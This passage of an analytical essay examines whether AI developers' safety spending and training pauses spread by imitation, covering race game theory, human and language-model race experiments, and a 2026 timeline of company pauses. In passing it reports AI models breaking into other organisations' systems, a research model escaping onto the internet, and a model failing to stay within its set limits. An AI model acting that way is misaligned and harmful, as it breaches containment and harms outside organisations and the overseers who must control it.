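Seeing a rival's progress also shows a developer where it stands in the race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) is the best-known source of the worry that this knowledge is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites it for the finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead developers to spend less on safety. But each developer in the 2016 model chooses its level of safety only once, so it can use information to judge how close the race is but not to enforce restraint.

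*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also examines how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. A developer might plausibly take more care on learning that it had overestimated its rivals, or less on learning that it had underestimated them.

So what an evaluator discloses matters. To enforce a pause, rivals need to know whether a developer has kept to it, but not necessarily how capable its best unreleased model is.

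### People racing in pairs

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people respond to a visible rival. Participants recruited online played companies in a two-player race, and 340 finished. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

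A winner could lose everything, and the risk rose in proportion to how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. After each round, players saw their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race.

If players must either always play Safe or always play Unsafe, this game has two equilibria when the maximum risk is between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent: both play Safe, or both play Unsafe. At 60 per cent, two safe players expect 59 points each, and either would drop to about 49 by switching to Unsafe. Two unsafe players expect about 27 each, and either would drop to about 5 by switching to Safe. As in the pacing model, nobody has private information about the danger.

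The range disappears once players can respond to each other. The study adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels tested. A player who opens with Unsafe and then copies gets half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and takes the whole prize at little risk. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, only strategies that open with Unsafe are equilibria. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to open with Safe and then copy, and two players who do this play Safe throughout.

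At each of these risk levels, then, only one kind of outcome is possible when rivals can respond to each other, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the ability to respond makes a second kind possible. Much of the difference is probably due to the prize, since a half-step lead wins all 100 points in the experiment, while a small lead in the pacing model raises profits only slightly.

People's choices varied less with risk than the theory suggests. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support two predictions made in advance, that the 60 and 90 per cent groups would differ and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

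The clearest pattern came from later, exploratory analysis. Players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe themselves, enough to raise a 45 per cent chance to 66 per cent. In a second analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by only about a third among players who had just chosen Safe, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

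The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$).

The experiment gives some reason to think that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it is poor evidence about AI companies. A firm answers to a board and investors, and has far more than £2 at stake. The game also leaves out the shared danger that makes restraint attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because only a winner can suffer a setback and a loser who played safe keeps their earnings. Finally, every player could see their rival's moves. Without a comparison group that couldn't, the study can't show whether visibility made people more or less careful.

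### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had AI language models play the same game and also ran races with three to five players. Before each choice, each model was given the round, the maximum risk, the state of the race and everyone's previous moves. Each model's choice stayed hidden from the others until all had answered.

In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Gemini models. Although GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, its choices did not depend on anything in particular. People's choices depended most on what their rival had just done, as did those of Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano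 responded more to the gap between the players.

A short description in the prompt could reverse how a model responded to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Larger groups did not consistently behave more or less safely than small ones.

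It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven they compared. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. When the prompt spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice, it played Unsafe 61 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent, although the rules had not changed.

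Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. The results are even weaker evidence about firms than those of the human experiment, because a model that behaves differently when someone rewords the prompt isn't a reliable stand-in for a company deciding whether to match a rival's pause.

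## Whether spending and pauses have spread among AI developers

Spending or restraint has spread if a developer spent more or held back because it saw a rival do so. To show this, we need to know that the rival moved first, that the developer could see the move, and that the developer then did something it would not otherwise have done. The last point is the hardest to establish because AI developers share customers, suppliers, regulators and much of their technology, so the same news often reaches them all at once and could lead them to act alike.

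### Shared news or imitation?

Suppose two developers each raise spending by 10 per cent after a new model turns out better than expected. The news alone might have justified the full increase. Or it might have justified only 5 per cent, with the other 5 per cent coming from each developer matching half of its rival's increase. An outsider who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart. Economists call this the reflection problem, after Charles Manski's work in the 1990s, because a person and their mirror image also move together, and the movements alone don't show which causes which.

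A problem that affects only one developer is more informative. Suppose one of two developers has a problem that would by itself make it cut spending by 6 per cent. If neither copies the other, the second developer's spending doesn't change. If each matches half of the other's change, the first cuts spending by 8 per cent and the second by 4 per cent.

AI developers can usually learn about their own risks from trouble at another developer. After a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He noted that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. A rival that slowed after the OpenAI incident might have been copying OpenAI's response, or it might have realised that its own models could cause a similar incident.

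A delay unrelated to danger, such as one caused by a fire at a developer's data centre, would be a cleaner test, because rivals that slowed afterwards would be responding to the delay itself.

### Have developers raced because their rivals did?

The largest technology companies have been raising their spending forecasts at around the same time. Alphabet raised its 2025 forecast from $75 billion to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. Over the same months, Meta raised the bottom of its range from $60 billion to $66 billion and then to $70 billion. In 2026, Amazon and Alphabet each raised their forecasts by $20 billion between January and July. Alphabet and Meta announced their October 2025 increases on the same day, so neither was responding to the other's announcement, although the overall pattern looks like companies keeping up with one another.

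Some of them may also have been building for the same customer. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and that Google and Amazon are both suppliers to Anthropic and shareholders in it. If Anthropic orders more computing power from the two companies, they both have to build more, and their forecasts rise together even if neither is watching the other.

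Executives have justified their spending in ways that at least indirectly involve rivals. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. Being slow is a bigger disadvantage when rivals are fast, so both arguments are consistent with a race in which each company spends because the others do, but they are equally consistent with a company planning to spend just as much even if its rivals did not expand.

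In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share listing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer in that position would lose substantial revenue if it skipped a generation while its rivals kept launching new models.

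The best evidence of a direct response to a rival concerns product releases. In late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini within days, but Altman had said before R1 came out that it was about two weeks away.

A response that December involved a larger sacrifice. After Google launched Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to postpone other projects, including advertising, and concentrate on improving ChatGPT, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. It's hard to explain this as developers reacting separately to the same news, because Altman was responding to one rival's release. But the memo was about keeping ChatGPT competitive as a product, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained larger models than it otherwise would have.

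Price cuts are harder to interpret. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, but both companies were also competing with freely downloadable models only about four months behind theirs.

One insider says that racing spreads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This admission is more credible because it is awkward for him, as his company was among the leaders when he wrote it. He doesn't say how large the effect is.

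### Policies that take rivals into account

Developers have also put their responses to rivals in writing. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

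Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition could be hard to satisfy. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every developer followed such a rule in a close race, none would pause, even if they all thought the danger warranted it.

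*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, describes another Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did too. Its author had dismissed this in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would never slow down. In the slowdown game, though, such a pledge can also support a slowdown. If every developer made it, they could all keep their word by either slowing together or racing together.

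These policies are good evidence that developers consider one another when deciding how careful to be. They are much weaker evidence that any of them has sped up or slowed down as a result, because a company can have such a clause for years without using it.

### Who slowed, and when

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Any later step could therefore be a response to these incidents rather than an imitation of rivals.

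| Date (2026) | Step | Words or action | Most direct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Scientists sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Words | Lack of tools for slowing AI |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | Action | Its own incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses a pause of several weeks in riskier training | Action | Probably its own incidents |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing and promises to admit outside evaluators | Words, with some action | Faster progress and OpenAI's incident |
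| By 14 September | Altman agrees and makes the same promise | Words, with some action | Amodei's proposal |
| 15 September | Zuckerberg implies that the industry need not slow, and cites Meta's delay of a model | Action by Meta alone | Its own safety concerns |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Launch | Ordinary business |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | Action | Its own incident |
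| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Action | Its own tests |
| 30 September | Google announces its first Gemini 4 model | Launch | Ordinary business |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay in training | Action | Fear of theft |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Launch | Ordinary business |
| November | OpenAI releases new Astra and Sol models | Launch | Ordinary business |
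| 18 November | Google releases another Gemini 4 model, Neon | Launch | Ordinary business |
| 30 November | Amodei gives details of the delay, and OpenAI proposes shared limits | Mostly words | Safety standards |

#### The summer pauses

In August, Anthropic disclosed its pause 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its own. That order is consistent with imitation, but each company had recently found that its own models had attacked outsiders, which could have led it to pause regardless of its rival. Anthropic's pause had also lasted for weeks by the time it was disclosed, so it may have begun before OpenAI disclosed its own.

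The technology columnist Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked almost paused on 19 August, although there was no formal agreement. He also mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before release. That plan would have given every developer the same reason to hold back, whether or not it was watching the others.

Signatories gave up little by signing the letter, and it did not commit any company to slow down. In it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The letter may still have mattered as a public signal. By the time of Siegler's column, "pacing the frontier" was already a familiar idea, and Amodei used the phrase for his title three weeks later.

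#### A pledge that a rival matched

Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that OpenAI's incident had shown what badly behaved agents could do. Neither reason was that a rival had slowed. He said Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did, but that limits on the pace of AI development would need coordination across the industry.

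Altman's reply is the clearest case of imitation in the sequence. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes him as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of several of the largest AI companies had backed the call by 14 September.

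Altman matched a promise to let evaluators in, which a company can keep without slowing its training. The promise was also less of a change than it seemed, because METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and METR was already studying the pace of development inside Anthropic.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither company has fully kept the promise. He writes that the companies let evaluators in but don't give them employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

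In findings published in early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was therefore accelerating when Amodei's essay called for a slowdown. The estimate doesn't show that the company sped up after the call, because METR was comparing with the previous year and the essay came out during its assessment.

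Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. So Anthropic's leadership worries that rivals would use details of its progress to race.

#### OpenAI's pause and its rivals' launches

OpenAI's pause in September was a costly action, but it lasted 11 days at most. It began after a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error on 20 September, and it ended on 1 October. OpenAI decided to restart after testing its own defences, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) doesn't mention any condition about rivals. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for similar reasons, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its set limits.

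Rivals' launches during the pause are poor evidence of how they responded to it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident and Google announced Gemini 4 eight days after that, but both must have built those models earlier. Google's behaviour over the following weeks is better evidence. It rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical round-up of reactions to Amodei. Google had disclosed its own incidents in September, so it had much the same reason to slow as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it kept launching models. It could have quietly paused training while releasing finished models, but nothing public suggests that it did.

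OpenAI also soon resumed launching models, and had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. It had shelved one model and released its successor about two months later.

#### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is the best candidate for a slowdown that sacrificed development time and spread from one developer to another. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI had paused shortly before. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought Anthropic might have become less worried about losing ground, noting that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount and that Chinese developers seemed to be falling behind. If that is right,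 OpenAI's pause reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by slowing, which is how a slowdown would spread in the coordination game.

Anthropic gives different reasons for its delay. Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no incident prompted the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus gives a narrower reason, protecting the model's weights against theft. Neither explanation mentions a rival's pause.

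The dates also don't show whether Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's pause. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, gives no date for Anthropic's decision to delay beyond "recently", so Anthropic may have decided before, during or after OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival that relied on public statements might have thought OpenAI was still paused. Anthropic could therefore have been responding to a pause that was already over.

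It is also hard to say how much progress was lost to the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is a real sacrifice for a company short of skilled people, but smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time.

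Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. The prospectus provides some assurance, because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

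Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, but only after launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Under its other new rule, it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for any of this. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the November essay, WPXI reports. A major index was adding the shares that same day, which forced index funds to buy them, so the rise may not mean that investors were rewarding restraint. If they were, other developers would have less to fear from slowing down.

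#### OpenAI's statement on 30 November

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. They also wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability. The timing suggests that they were replying to him, but they did not announce a new pause.

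OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example is the September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". If OpenAI didn't know how careful its rivals were, it can't have paused because it saw them being careful. This also fits the earlier finding that rivals can see one another's purchases and launches much better than their restraint.

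Before the essays appeared, OpenAI tried to make progress more visible by publishing figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and calling on other developers to do the same. If they did, everyone could see roughly how fast each developer was advancing, although the figures would still be self-reported.

### Coordination, or several companies with the same problem?

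On the most favourable reading, the events of 2026 started a self-fulfilling slowdown. Developers had raced partly because each expected the others to, and the incidents and the letter made it seem more likely that others would hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within days, and Anthropic delayed its next model after OpenAI paused again. Both companies now say their restraint depends at least partly on what others do.

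Amodei also says good practices can spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This would be imitation prompted by private conversations rather than a public signal. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. It's also unclear whether a practice that gives up months of progress would help with hiring.

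The case against pauses having spread is stronger for costly actions. Every pause at OpenAI followed trouble with its own models, and it restarted when it was satisfied with its own defences. Its autumn pause ended a month before Anthropic's delay was due to begin. In a slowdown that sustains itself, each developer keeps holding back because the others still are, so the pauses should overlap. The August pauses may have overlapped, but both companies were dealing with incidents at the time. Meta delayed a model for its own reasons while its chief executive played down the need for others to slow, and Google kept launching.

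A rough calculation shows how little Anthropic's delay proves. Suppose each of OpenAI's three main American rivals had a 30 per cent chance of announcing a costly delay that autumn for its own reasons, and a 60 per cent chance if developers also tend to copy one another's pauses. One of them, Anthropic, announced a delay, which doubles the odds of copying. Google and Meta did not announce one after OpenAI's September pause, and each of these multiplies the odds by 40/70. An observer who began at even odds of copying would end up at

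$$\frac{0.6}{0.3}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^2\approx 0.65$$

or a probability of about 40 per cent. The percentages are invented, and a secret pause at Google would change the answer. The calculation also treats the three decisions as independent once we know whether developers copy. But it shows why one follower is weak evidence when two other rivals didn't follow.

Even clear proof that developers copy each other would not show that both a race and a slowdown were possible, because developers can also respond strongly to public signals when there is only one equilibrium. To show that expectations alone could have changed the outcome, we would need to see developers switch between racing and slowing while their costs and their evidence about the danger hardly changed.

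#### Data that would help

The most useful record would be each developer's training plans, filed with an outside evaluator before any rival announced a pause. The evaluator could later compare planned and actual dates, which no one can now do for Anthropic's delay. Minutes of the decision to delay would also help if they recorded what executives believed about their rivals, including whether they expected OpenAI to stay paused. Evaluators could also regularly ask executives how likely each rival was to slow down, to detect changes in expectations before anyone acted on them.

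OpenAI restarted on 1 October, but the public didn't learn of it until the announcement on 23 October. This delay offers another test of whether rivals respond to public news. If a rival that had slowed sped up only after 23 October, it was probably responding to the announcement. If it sped up in early October, it either had other reasons or had heard privately.

Anthropic's delay allows a comparison like the one from the Argentine credit registry. Rivals could already read the main fact in the October prospectus, but it became headline news only on 30 November. If rivals reacted to the essay but not to the prospectus, the reason may be that everyone else now knew too. OpenAI's statement came within hours of the essay, but it took little effort to make and the company may have prepared it in advance. The essay also contained new proposals and details, so it did more than publicize what the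 prospectus had disclosed.

A delay to OpenAI's next large training run would be much better evidence, provided someone outside the company had recorded the planned start date before 30 November.
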